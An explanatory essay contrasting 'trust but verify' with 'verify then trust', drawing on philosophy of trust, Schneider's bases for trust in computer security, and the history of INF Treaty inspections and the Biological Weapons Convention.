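# "Trust but verify" and "verify then trust" in arms control and computer security

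## What the two slogans mean, and how trust differs from faith

"Trust, but verify" is a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan, US president from 1981 to 1989, made famous in English by repeating it about nuclear arms control with the Soviet Union. It means relying on a partner and checking on them during or after that reliance. Security engineers later adopted it as a motto, but many now prefer the reverse, "verify, then trust", which means relying on a person, a state or a piece of software only after a check has succeeded, and only for what the check covered.

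The proverb "trust but verify" sounds slightly contradictory, because someone who trusts a partner seems to have no reason to check. In *Trust or verification?*, a study of a US–Soviet missile treaty, Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016) describe two rival views of how trust and verification are related. In the first, verification is a substitute for trust, so a demand for more inspection signals less trust. In the second, which they favour, governments agree to intrusive inspection only if they already expect the other side to behave decently, because being inspected leaves them exposed. Both views conflict with Reagan's idea that trust and verification are separate things that go well together.

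Much of the trouble comes from the word "trust". MeatballWiki's *TrustButVerify*, an anonymous wiki page and not an authoritative source, states clearly that checking is dishonest or inconsistent only if trust means complete faith. If trust means reliance in proportion to evidence, there is no contradiction, since checking is one way to get the evidence.

### The terms

Philosophers who write about trust often use the example of a parent who lends the family car to a teenager, and this example will illustrate all the terms here.

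*Trust* means relying on a person, a state or a component to behave as expected, so that its failure would do harm. A parent who hands a teenager the car keys trusts the teenager in this sense, even if the parent is nervous. *Faith* is trust without evidence about the thing trusted. A parent who has never seen the teenager drive, and lends the car because "we are a careful family", acts on faith, even if the teenager turns out to be an excellent driver.

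*Trusted* and *trustworthy* mean different things. A trusted component is one whose failure can harm you, while a trustworthy one will behave as expected. A teenager becomes trusted when given the car keys, but that doesn't make the teenager a better driver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* draws a similar distinction, treating trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the person trusted. In software, components are routinely trusted without being trustworthy. According to *Trusted vs trustworthy components*, from the Russian security company Kaspersky, designers designate certain components as trusted because the system's security goals depend on them, whether or not the components deserve it, and then use code analysis to make them trustworthy.

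*Verification* means gathering evidence about whether a claim or promise holds, by means the checked party does not control. Reading a log from a device in the car counts if the teenager cannot edit it, but asking the teenager "did you keep to the speed limit?" does not. A United Nations panel of government experts similarly defined verification in arms control as collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. Ola Dahlman, a specialist in verifying nuclear test bans, cites the panel in *Arms control verification* (2010), a journal issue from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Dahlman adds that verification happens all day without people noticing, such as when they count their change or when inspectors look at their train tickets and tax returns.

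Under "trust but verify", the parent gives the teenager the car keys tonight and reads the log tomorrow. Under "verify then trust", the parent first rides along on a drive around town in daylight. If the teenager drives well, the parent allows daylight trips around town but not motorway trips at night, because the test drive gave no evidence about those.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. Suppose a trip without incident is worth $20 to the family and a scrape would cost it $2,000. Lending the car is worthwhile only if the chance of a scrape is below about 1 in 100. If insurance cuts the family's loss to $500, a chance of 1 in 26 is tolerable, ignoring the premium. People seldom put numbers on it, but the political theorist Russell Hardin described rational trust in much this way. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he said that one makes a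 rough estimate that the other person will be trustworthy and corrects it as new evidence comes in.

Checks can mislead, too. The MeatballWiki page describes clever teenagers who learn to outwit their parents' checks, so the parents come to trust them more when, by their own standards, they should trust them less. These parents would be better off not checking and recognizing that they don't know whether their teenagers are trustworthy.

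### Three bases for trusting a component

Parts of computer security's vocabulary blur trust and faith. In *Defining, Computing, and Interpreting Trust* (2000), Faigin, Clifford and colleagues defined trust as "an axiomatic acceptance of some quality or statement", which is close to a definition of faith. In *Axiomatic and Behavioural Trust*, the computer scientist Clark Thomborson remarks that the definition security theorists routinely use has little apparent connection with those of sociologists and psychologists.

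Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, offered a more useful account in *Putting Trust in Security Engineering*, a 2018 column in Communications of the ACM. For Schneider, trusting a component means asserting a belief that it will behave as expected despite attacks or failures. Someone who tells a colleague "we should trust this component" may be asking the colleague to ignore the possibility that it is compromised, or may be claiming to have evidence that nobody can subvert certain parts of its behaviour. In the second case, the colleague can ask to see the evidence and may find it less convincing than the speaker did. Schneider sorts the possible grounds for such a belief into three classes, which engineers often combine.

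Trust has an *axiomatic* basis when people accept it on faith. The usual example is a company that buys a router because of the maker's reputation. *Bases for Trust in a Supply Chain* (Schneider and Sherman, 2021) defines this class as any rationale that uses no evidence derived from the system itself. It includes the country where the developer is based, the developer's certifications, its staff's degrees, and the threat of fines or lost business. Calling all of this faith is a little severe, since a firm that would lose customers over a security hole has a reason to look for holes, and a buyer may know this. But that is knowledge about the firm, and the router may still contain a mistake the firm never noticed or something an intruder put there. Schneider also observes that axiomatic trust is hard to pass on, because one person's good opinion of a company gives another person nothing to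 examine.

An *analytic* basis for trust comes from studying the component. One way is to test it, which in the car example is the parent's ride around town. Testing can reveal bad behaviour but can almost never rule it out, because there are too many cases. A routine that takes just two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need around 10²² years to finish. Testers therefore pick a sample and assume it is the right one. The alternative is formal verification, in which a person or program proves mathematically that the component has some property. A proof can cover every input, but it covers only the property somebody thought to state, and it requires a description of the component's internals, which the maker may refuse to release. Analytic trust is easy to pass on to others, since anyone who doubts the result can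 rerun the tests or check the proof, and checking a proof takes a far simpler program than finding one.

Microsoft has given governments controlled access to the source code of Windows since 2003, and in 2010 the Chinese manufacturer Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, where British officials and telephone companies could examine its equipment. Schneider and Sherman point out that the examined copy may differ from the copies in service, in which case the findings of even a careful analysis do not apply to them.

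A *synthesized* basis for trust comes from the way the parts fit together, typically from a mechanism that confines a component so that its misbehaviour does less damage. A device that stops the car from exceeding 60 miles an hour lets the parent worry less about the teenager's judgement. A firewall similarly limits which requests reach a program. The argument often depends on two defences being independent. A cash machine requires both a card and a PIN, so a thief who steals only a wallet cannot withdraw money. Schneider adds in a footnote that a kidnapper usually gets both the wallet and the person who knows the PIN, so the two defences share a weakness. Likewise, running five copies of a program and taking the majority answer gives little protection if all five contain the same flaw.

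### Where the trust goes after a check

None of the three bases removes the need to trust something. The parent who relies on the speed limiter now trusts the limiter and whoever fitted it. An engineer who accepts a proof trusts the program that checked it, and one who accepts test results trusts the choice of tests. In Schneider's account, analysing a component or adding a protective mechanism replaces one assumption with another.

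His Communications of the ACM column gives a hypothetical example with several layers, in which a company runs a service that works correctly as long as no other program interferes with it.

1. The company runs the service in its own *process*, a compartment that the operating system keeps separate from other programs. The company no longer has to assume that the other programs are harmless, but it has to trust the operating system to enforce the separation.
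2. Operating systems are huge and full of flaws. So the company runs this one with nothing on it except the service, inside a *virtual machine*, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Other programs run elsewhere and cannot easily attack this operating system, so the company can trust it less.
3. A program called a *hypervisor* creates the virtual machines and keeps them apart. The company now has to trust the hypervisor.

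The company has gained something, because a hypervisor can be much smaller than an operating system and people can understand it more thoroughly. A fair test of any such shift in trust is whether the new object of trust is easier to examine than the old one.

A hypervisor isolates programs only across the channels that its designers thought of. In 2018 researchers published an attack called Spectre that used a channel most designers had not considered. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions will come next and carries them out in advance, then undoes the results if the guess was wrong. But data it fetched along the way stays in its cache, a small fast memory. An attacker can trigger a wrong guess in which the processor fetches one location or another depending on a secret value, then infer the secret by timing memory accesses to find out which location is in the cache.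 Designers had assumed, mostly without writing it down, that programs could learn nothing from work the processor had undone.

### How faith weakens security

Schneider writes in the column that "assumptions are potential vulnerabilities." If a component behaves well only while some assumption holds, an attacker can make it misbehave by making the assumption false. The buffer overflow, an older kind of attack, works this way. A programmer sets aside room for 64 characters of a user's name and assumes that no name will be longer. The attacker sends 500 characters, and the extra ones overwrite neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the instruction the program will run next.

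Attackers have an advantage when a system depends on many assumptions. If there are fifty, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all fifty hold is only about 60 per cent. Attackers also look for the weakest assumption rather than striking at random. How many assumptions they can exploit depends on who they are. The Communications of the ACM column uses a ranking from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, in which some attackers can only reuse known attacks, some can find new flaws, and the most capable can plant flaws by getting into a supplier.

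Treating faith as trust makes this worse because it leaves the assumptions unstated. "We trust this vendor" may mean believing that the vendor's programmers made no serious mistakes, that nobody broke into the vendor's computers, and that the delivered copy matches the one the vendor built. Once engineers list these beliefs, they can ask whether an attacker could make each one false and what checking it would require. Otherwise, they have nothing specific to investigate and will probably learn which belief was wrong only after an attacker exploits it.

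### The view that trust means not checking

Many philosophers would object to this way of talking because they think trust is more than reliance and that checking damages it. Annette Baier, whose 1986 essay began much of the modern discussion, called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if the roots were healthy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates her point with a parent who lends a teenager the car. The parent can buy extra insurance and still trust the teenager, since insurance only reduces the loss, but a parent who secretly follows the teenager to work seems to have stopped trusting.

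On this view, a person who trusts and is let down can feel betrayed, but one who merely relied can only be disappointed. Some philosophers reject the natural conclusion that nobody can trust a machine, among them Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that trusting something, in one important sense, means relying on it without thinking about whether it is reliable, as climbers do with their ropes. People have limited attention and could not get through a day if they questioned everything.

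Trusting someone without checking can also do good that checking would undo. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car, half expecting the teenager to abuse the favour but hoping that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. Philosophers call this *therapeutic trust*. Following the car to check would probably defeat its purpose.

Gordon (2022), in *When Monitoring Facilitates Trust*, accepts that checking often erodes trust but denies that it always does. Her main example is an invented couple, Sam and Alice, after Alice discovers that Sam has had an affair. Alice can no longer put much weight on Sam's promises, but can use concrete evidence that the affair is over. Gordon argues that a period of monitoring can help supply this evidence, drawing on counselling literature by therapists who treat real couples. She makes a good case that checking can repair trust after a betrayal,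 but gives less reason to think that it is harmless where nothing has gone wrong.

How much of the objection applies depends on what one is trusting. Between people, and to some degree between governments, a check can give offence or discourage good behaviour, and a sensible policy takes that harm into account. Software can't be offended or discouraged, so only Nguyen's point about attention still applies to it. That point is compatible with "verify then trust", because Nguyen allows that an unquestioning attitude can grow out of deliberation. For example, a climber with an old rope ought to consider how that rope has been used, which matters more than the manufacturer's goodwill, and can then climb without thinking about it.

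### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

Arrangements that combine trust with checking differ mainly in when the check happens, who has the burden of proof, what happens if evidence is missing, and what people still take on faith.

The first serious quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over disarmament was about timing. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, with the United States giving up its weapons only as working controls came into force. Five days later Andrei Gromyko proposed for the Soviet Union that states first ban the weapons and then work out how to enforce the ban. *The politics of verification*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, recounts how a later Soviet ambassador mocked the American approach as arguing over how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in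 the woods. The Americans would have replied that there is little point in a ban that nobody can enforce.

Either the party that wants others to rely on it must show that it is reliable, or the party that doubts must justify the doubt. Philosophers have long disagreed about a similar question in ordinary conversation. Some hold that a listener may believe what people say unless there is a reason for doubt. Others hold that a listener needs positive grounds for believing a speaker, because their interests may differ. The first position suits a village, while the second suits a network full of strangers, where lying has almost no consequences for the liar.

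When evidence is missing, people have to choose a default. If the speed log is blank, the parent can lend the car again or keep the keys until the log works. The choice matters because anyone with something to hide would want a blank log. Some evidence is always hard to get. Dahlman notes in the UNIDIR issue that it is fairly straightforward to confirm what a state has declared at a given site, but far harder to establish that it has no undeclared sites. Refusing to rely on anything without complete evidence can also go wrong, because it can reach the point where no evidence could ever be enough. Distrust is then as insensitive to evidence as faith is. Wheeler and colleagues describe hardliners in Reagan's first administration who assumed that the Soviet Union was cheating even without direct evidence, and who took signs of compliance as a disguise.

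We always take something on faith, if only because every check uses instruments and helpers that nobody has checked at that moment. In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) goes further and treats trust as a basic stance that inquiry depends on. If that is right, the parent reading the speed log cannot eliminate faith, but can still find out who made the device and whether the teenager knows how to unplug it.

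## The 1987 missile treaty behind Reagan's phrase

Reagan made the proverb famous while negotiating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Washington on 8 December 1987. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Western European governments worried most about the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile that could reach their capitals from deep inside the Soviet Union. The United States had responded by basing Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in allied countries. The treaty gave both sides three years to destroy all the missiles it banned.

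### Where the proverb came from

Suzanne Massie, an American writer on Russian culture, taught Reagan the proverb. She first met him in January 1984. They met more than 20 times according to Meduza's obituary, *Suzanne Massie, former Reagan advisor* (2025), but Massie counts 18 meetings in *The Reagan Years 1984-88*. In The World's *Suzanne Massie taught President Ronald Reagan this important Russian phrase* (2014), she says she taught it to him at a lunch just before he left to meet Gorbachev at Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. She told him that Russians like to talk in proverbs and that an actor could learn this one in a minute. According to the Wilson Center's *Reagan's Evolving Views of Russians and their Relevance Today*, a summary of her 2008 lecture, she had just asked him what he wanted from the Russians, and he had answered that he wanted to get rid of every atomic weapon.

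According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), the American record of the first morning at Reykjavik, Reagan quoted the proverb in Russian almost at once, warning that verification would probably be one of the hardest subjects. Gorbachev smiled and said he knew it. Later that morning, Gorbachev said the Soviet Union would accept any necessary means of verification, including on-site inspection, and expected the same from the Americans. Soviet governments had long resisted on-site inspection because they saw it as a cover for spying, so this offer probably did more for verification than the proverb.

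At the signing, Reagan called "trust but verify" an old Russian maxim, but it may be no older than the Soviet Union. Vladimir Dal's large nineteenth-century collection of Russian proverbs has nothing like it. English-language writers often credit Lenin, who urged his followers to check everything but did not use this wording in his works. Konstantin Dushenko, who studies the history of sayings, dates "trust and verify" as a set phrase to 1938, late in Stalin's Great Purge. The party leadership had just condemned local officials for persecuting members indiscriminately. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, used the phrase in the title of a leading article to urge suspicious officials to trust more, arguing that only an enemy gained from blind distrust.

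Nobody knows for certain where Massie learned the phrase. The Los Angeles Times' *President Is a Proverb-ial Storyteller With Russians* suggests Dmitri Shagin, a young Leningrad dissident whom she had asked about proverbs and jokes. Shagin watched the Washington summit on television and heard Reagan say what Shagin called "my words". He is a plausible source, but the phrase was common enough in the Soviet press that she could have come across it elsewhere.

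### What the phrase did for the treaty

At the treaty signing in December 1987, Reagan apologized for his pronunciation and recited the proverb again, according to the Reagan Library's *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987). "You repeat that at every meeting," Gorbachev said, and the audience laughed. "I like it," Reagan replied. He then said the agreement contained the most stringent verification regime in history, with each country's inspection teams living on the other's territory.

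With the phrase, Reagan could show Soviet leaders, in their own language, that he was willing to make a deal, while assuring American conservatives, many of whom thought the Soviet Union would cheat on any agreement, that he did not intend to take its word. The Los Angeles Times judged that it "went a long way" towards placating conservatives with deep reservations about the treaty. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 in May 1988, though it is hard to separate the effect of the slogan from that of the treaty's inspections or Reagan's reputation as an anti-communist. Jesse Helms, a Republican senator who opposed the treaty, was still attacking its verification a year later.

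The On-Site Inspection Agency, which the United States set up to carry out its side of the inspections, wrote in its history that "Trust but Verify" was the concept behind the treaty. How well the slogan fits the treaty is debatable. John Kindervag, who later popularized zero trust in computer networks, thought security engineers had misread the slogan. Under the treaty's rules, each side relied on the other for some things and refused to for others.

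### Declaring the missiles and counting them

Verification began with each side telling the other what it had. A memorandum attached to the treaty (text in Reagan Library, 1987) listed every missile, launcher and associated structure that either side possessed on 1 November 1987, and where each one was. Each side had to update these figures within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force on 1 June 1988, and then every six months. When a side moved a missile between sites, it had to report the move within 48 hours of completing it. The report had to list the missile's locations along the way, with at least one for every four days of the trip.

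The declaration could be false, but it made other evidence more useful. The treaty allowed the longer-range missiles only at listed sites or in transit between them, for at most 25 days. A satellite photograph of an SS-20 in an unlisted forest would therefore show a violation, even if the analyst didn't know how many SS-20s the Soviet Union owned. Once the three years were up, the treaty allowed none of these missiles, so finding even one anywhere would show a violation.

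Between 1 July and 29 August 1988, American and Soviet teams carried out *baseline inspections* to check the declarations against what was at the sites. According to the official history of the inspections, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts, American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams made 31 inspections of American sites. Together they recorded 7,681 items that the treaty covered. The agency's later totals are slightly higher, at 117 American inspections and 34 Soviet ones.

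The inspectors also needed to know what the banned missiles looked like, and did not want to rely on the owning country's figures. An American team under Commander John Williams went to six Soviet sites, picked one missile of each type at random and measured it. Roland Lajoie, the general in charge of the American agency, gives an example in *The INF Treaty* of how much access this took. Soviet officials first told his inspectors that the SS-20 became so unstable outside its climate-controlled canister that nobody ever took it out. The Soviets eventually took one out and separated its two stages, which the Americans measured and weighed with their own instruments.

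The hosts typically had little time to prepare for a visit. The inspectors flew to an agreed airport and named the site only after landing, and the hosts then had nine hours to get them there. Up to ten inspectors could spend 24 hours at the site, post people at its exits and look into any building or vehicle big enough to hold a banned item. The treaty's inspection protocol, also on the Federation of American Scientists website, protected the hosts too. Their escorts could examine the inspectors' equipment on arrival, and only the hosts could take photographs, using the inspectors' instant cameras and giving each side a copy.

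### Watching the missiles go, and coming back later

Each side destroyed its missiles in front of the other's inspectors. In these *elimination inspections*, the inspectors checked that the right missile was there, moved to a safe distance while the other side burned or exploded it, and returned to look at the remains. The Soviet Union disposed of 72 SS-20s by launching them, which the treaty allowed for up to 100 missiles. The American air force drained the fuel from its cruise missiles and sawed them in half. The rules required launchers to be cut somewhere other than an assembly joint, so that nobody could bolt them back together.

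Lajoie attended the first destruction of an SS-20, at the Kapustin Yar test range in August 1988. A rainstorm interrupted the measuring, and several inspectors stepped inside the missile's canister to keep dry. Four years earlier, when he was a military attaché in Moscow, he would have been in serious trouble for getting within 100 miles of the range.

The United States destroyed its last cruise missile covered by the treaty on 1 May 1991 and its last Pershing II on 6 May. The Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20 on 12 May. According to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), inspectors had by then seen 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles destroyed. The totals did not include nuclear warheads. Each side could remove a missile's warhead and guidance system before taking it to the elimination site, and the treaty allowed it to keep the warhead.

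*Close-out inspections* confirmed that a base no longer had banned missiles or their special structures. If the other side did not inspect within 60 days, the base counted as eliminated anyway, so in this case the owner got the benefit of missing evidence. This risk was tolerable because inspectors could return later.

They did so through *short-notice inspections*, which each side could carry out for 13 years. Each side was allowed 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. By June 1994 each had used 105, its full quota to that point. American inspectors could revisit a former SS-20 base that might by then house permitted missiles, or a former missile site in Czechoslovakia that, according to Lajoie, was reportedly going to become a sanatorium. If inspectors chose at random from the 117 Soviet locations on the list, each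 location had about a one in six chance of a visit in each of the first three years and about one in twelve in each of the last five.

Lajoie's inspectors could go only to listed sites and look only for listed systems, so he stressed that this was not an "anyplace, anytime" regime. He could be very certain about what was happening at those sites, but he thought that *national technical means*, a state's own monitoring from outside, were far more important because they could cover the whole Soviet Union. The treaty supported this monitoring by barring each side from interfering with the other's satellites. For up to three years, each side could also ask the other, six times a year, to open the garage roofs at a base for longer-range mobile missiles and wheel the missiles out for photographs.

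The first year went well. The Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st Year* (1989) reports that in June 1989 the US secretary of state, James Baker, told Congress that a few anomalies had come up but his government was satisfied there had been no violations. Each side had alleged about half a dozen minor violations, most involving a single training missile or launcher that its owner had apparently lost track of until a spy satellite spotted it. This supports Lajoie's view of satellites and suggests that both governments could make honest mistakes in their declarations.

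### Telling two missiles apart inside a closed canister

The hardest problem was at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow. A factory there had assembled SS-20s and still assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty permitted. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the two missiles had similar first stages, came in canisters of similar size and weight, and left the factory in similar railway cars. The Soviet Union might therefore have kept making SS-20s and shipped them as SS-25s.

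The negotiators dealt with this by letting up to 30 American inspectors live beside the factory for up to 13 years. They could not go inside, but they could patrol its 4.7-kilometre perimeter and check everything that came out. In return, up to 30 Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II and was still operating, with 400 to 500 vehicles entering and leaving each week. The Americans at Votkinsk had 28 television cameras and an infrared scanner to measure passing vehicles, while the Soviet inspectors at Magna had four cameras and measured them with a striped pole.

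At Votkinsk, the check worked roughly as follows.

1. Before a large shipment reached the gate, the factory had to declare whether it contained a missile or stage at least as large and heavy as an SS-20 or its longest stage. Sensors in the ground set off an alarm whenever a vehicle left.
2. The inspectors measured the vehicle and could weigh it. If it was too small or too light to hold an SS-20, it could go.
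3. If it was big enough but the factory had declared no missile, the factory had to show that any large container inside did not hold one.
4. If the factory had declared a missile, the inspectors entered the railway car and measured the canister. This could expose a canister of the wrong size, but it could not settle whether one of the right size held an SS-20.
5. Once an American X-ray machine called CargoScan was running, every missile car went through it. The image let inspectors measure the stages inside the canister.
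6. Eight times a year, the inspectors could choose a canister and have it opened.

An inspector looking into an open canister wanted to know how many stages the missile had and how long the second one was, to tell an SS-20 from an SS-25. The SS-20 has two stages, and its second is 2.87 metres long. The SS-25 has three, and its second is 3.07 metres long. Seeing past the third stage was difficult, so in 1989 the Americans were negotiating for an instrument that they could insert into the canister to measure the second. They worried in particular about a shorter SS-20 inside a sleeve made to look like an SS-25. Lajoie doubted that anyone would try this at the one place in the Soviet Union where 30 Americans lived outside the gate, but he thought it worth ruling out.

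If a canister at the factory gate was of the type used to launch the banned missiles, it counted as a complete missile unless its owner proved otherwise to the other side's satisfaction. According to the official history on the Federation of American Scientists site, George Connell, one of the two American commanders at Votkinsk, told a reporter that he was "paid to be skeptical", that everything was suspect, and that it was up to the Soviets to prove otherwise.

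### Why eight openings could deter cheating

Suppose, for illustration, that 60 missile cars leave Votkinsk in a year and one hides an SS-20. If the inspectors choose eight at random to open, they have an 8 in 60 chance, or about 13 per cent, of finding it. The chance would be 8 per cent with 100 cars and 27 per cent with 30.

The low chance of finding a single hidden missile was not a serious weakness, because one extra SS-20 would have been of little use to a country that already had thousands of other warheads. To rebuild a useful force, the Soviet Union would have had to cheat repeatedly. If it hid one missile a year, inspectors would have about a 51 per cent chance of finding at least one after five years (1 − (52/60)⁵), and about an 84 per cent chance after thirteen. If it hid ten among the 60 cars in a single year, inspectors would have about a 79 per cent chance of opening at least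 one of the cars that held them.

The penalty for being caught also matters. An SS-20 found hidden at the gate could not be a clerical error, and its discovery would probably have destroyed the treaty and helped everyone in Washington who opposed the next one. With a 13 per cent chance of being caught, hiding one missile is a bad bet if the harm from discovery would be more than six and a half times the missile's value.

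All of this depends on the inspectors choosing canisters unpredictably. If they always opened the first eight of the year, the factory could put an SS-20 in the ninth without risk. Random selection prevents the factory from knowing in advance which canister will be safe, but the factory could still wait until the inspectors had used their eighth opening and ship the missile before the new year. The inspectors' best response would be to save one opening, even if they never used it.

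The canister openings were especially important at first because CargoScan was late. The inspectors arrived in July 1988, but the machine was not in regular use until the end of March 1990. For about 20 months, most missiles left after only external measurements. The Americans had accepted an arrangement close to "trust but verify", in which they relied on opening a sample of canisters until the machine was ready.

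In February 1990, American inspectors declared the X-ray machine ready and insisted that every departing missile go through it. Soviet officials disagreed that it was ready. They were unsure how a powerful X-ray would affect the missile's solid fuel and what design secrets it might reveal. Their worry was reasonable, because a machine that could image more than the permitted slice of the missile might have shown details of the rocket motor. The side under inspection therefore needed to verify the inspectors' instruments too.

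When a railway car came out of the factory on 1 March, the two sides disagreed about what to do with it. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, describes the dispute in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, published in The Moscow Times. The two sides moved the car into an inspection building and waited together while diplomats argued. Two Washington columnists reported that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on the Americans, but Lifflander remembers the guards putting their rifles on the floor while the two sides threw a foam football around. On 9 March the American commander asked for the canister to be opened instead of scanned, and the inspectors shone torches along the missile and saw three stages. The factory then sent the missile away unscanned. The American government called the episode an "ambiguity" rather than a violation. Defence officials from both countries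 settled the remaining differences, and scanning began by the end of the month.

From then on, inspections at Votkinsk were much closer to "verify then trust", at least for missiles leaving by the gate. The previous summer, the American ambassador, Jack Matlock, had argued in remarks preserved on the Federation of American Scientists site that conscientiously fulfilling one treaty "breeds trust" that helps with other questions. The peaceful end of the CargoScan dispute is some evidence for this. By then the inspectors had nearly two years of good working relations, and both governments had reasons to treat a serious disagreement as a technical one.

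### The missile that ended the treaty

Inspections ended in 2001, when the 13 years allowed for them ran out, but the ban itself had no end date. After 2001, each side relied on its satellites and other intelligence, the notifications they still sent one another, and a joint commission where they could raise complaints. The Soviet Union had broken up by then, but Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine were still exchanging notifications with the United States 25 years after the signing, according to a State Department statement published by the research website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces.

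In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. The State Department repeated the finding every year from 2015 to 2017, according to Russia Matters. Russia denied the violation and made its own accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

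Some specialists hoped that another inspection could settle the matter. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018) described a proposal for one-time visits in which Russia would show the 9M729 and the United States its launchers in Romania. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) urged Russia to exhibit the missile, citing a precedent. In 1984 the Reagan administration had charged that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded a 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests. The two countries agreed in 1987 to let each other's experts measure a test on site, which helped resolve the dispute.

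The 9M729 was harder to settle in this way because the dispute was about its range. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it can cover in its standard design before the fuel runs out. An inspector can count the stages of an SS-25 by looking, but can tell little from the outside of a cruise missile about its fuel tank or how efficiently its engine burns. In January 2019 Russia displayed a 9M729 launcher and canister near Moscow and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres, just under the limit. American officials stayed away and said that a static display could not prove the missile's range.

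President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that he planned to leave the treaty. Gorbachev said that the decision was not the work of "a great mind", according to Russia Matters' *Remembering Reykjavik* (2018). The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019 and withdrew on 2 August. Russia said that it would not deploy missiles banned by the treaty unless the United States did. There were no inspections to verify this promise, and the United States regarded it as already broken. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the promise, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

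### What the old inspections would have missed

The treaty became easier to break when inspections ended in 2001. But I doubt the inspections of the 1990s would have caught the 9M729 even if they had continued, so their end probably wasn't why the treaty failed.

The permanent monitors were stationed at a single ballistic-missile factory, and cruise missiles were made elsewhere. The short-notice visits covered only sites on the original list. Inspectors there could recognize a listed missile by its dimensions but had no reference dimensions for a new one. New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range weapons, did not cover missiles of this kind.

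The treaty's testing rules also left a gap. It banned cruise missiles on land but allowed them on ships and aircraft, so it let the two countries test the permitted kinds from fixed launchers at test sites. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had exploited this by first testing the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, then testing the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Either test could look legal by itself. Detecting the violation meant establishing that both tests used the same missile, which would take sustained intelligence work and which a team on a 24-hour visit could easily miss.

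American intelligence says it did establish this, so any violation was detected. But the two countries no longer had a way to produce evidence that both accepted. At Votkinsk and the missile bases, an inspector and an escort had signed each measurement, and each government had kept a copy of the report. By 2014 the American case rested largely on secret sources that Washington would not fully disclose, and Russia could deny it. Allied governments eventually backed the American finding, but members of the public had to decide which government to believe.

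## Treaties that relied on good faith

The INF Treaty gave each side's inspectors years of access to the other's missile bases. Governments have also signed arms treaties with no inspections, because one side refused them or both thought them unnecessary. Neither the 1972 ban on biological weapons nor the 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads included inspections, and their results were very different. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, began with frequent inspections but had none in its final years.

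### The germ-weapons ban that had no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It grew out of a 1968 British proposal to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union at first opposed this because earlier agreements had treated the two together, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons without asking for anything in return. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the International Committee of the Red Cross, credits this step with helping to win over the states that had objected.

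Western governments had wanted inspections. In 1971 the Soviet Union offered to support a ban on biological weapons if the verification provisions were removed, and the United States and Britain agreed because a ban without the Soviet Union would have achieved little. American officials also thought the risk was small, since few armed forces relied on biological weapons for deterrence and the United States had already decided to destroy its own. By contrast, many states kept chemical weapons to deter chemical attacks and would not give them up without proof that others had done the same.

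Inspections would also have been difficult. The convention allows a state to keep any germ in quantities it can justify for peaceful or protective purposes, so a legal culture and an illegal one may differ only in their owner's intent. The same fermenter can make vaccine one month and grow anthrax the next. A culture that can start a weapons programme is also easier to hide than an SS-20 missile, because it fits in a pocket and the missile was over 16 metres long.

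A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation. The biologist Rosenberg writes in *Allergic Reaction* that the lack of verification proved to be a weakness almost immediately, as people realized that biotechnology could produce new and more effective weapons.

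The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official custodians, and it expanded its weapons programme soon after signing. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed for a civilian drug company. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Engineers designed a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, to produce about 300 tonnes of anthrax in under a year if war threatened. Much of the public detail comes from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, who left for the United States in 1992. Specialists dispute some of his claims, but other former staff and later foreign visitors have confirmed the main outline.

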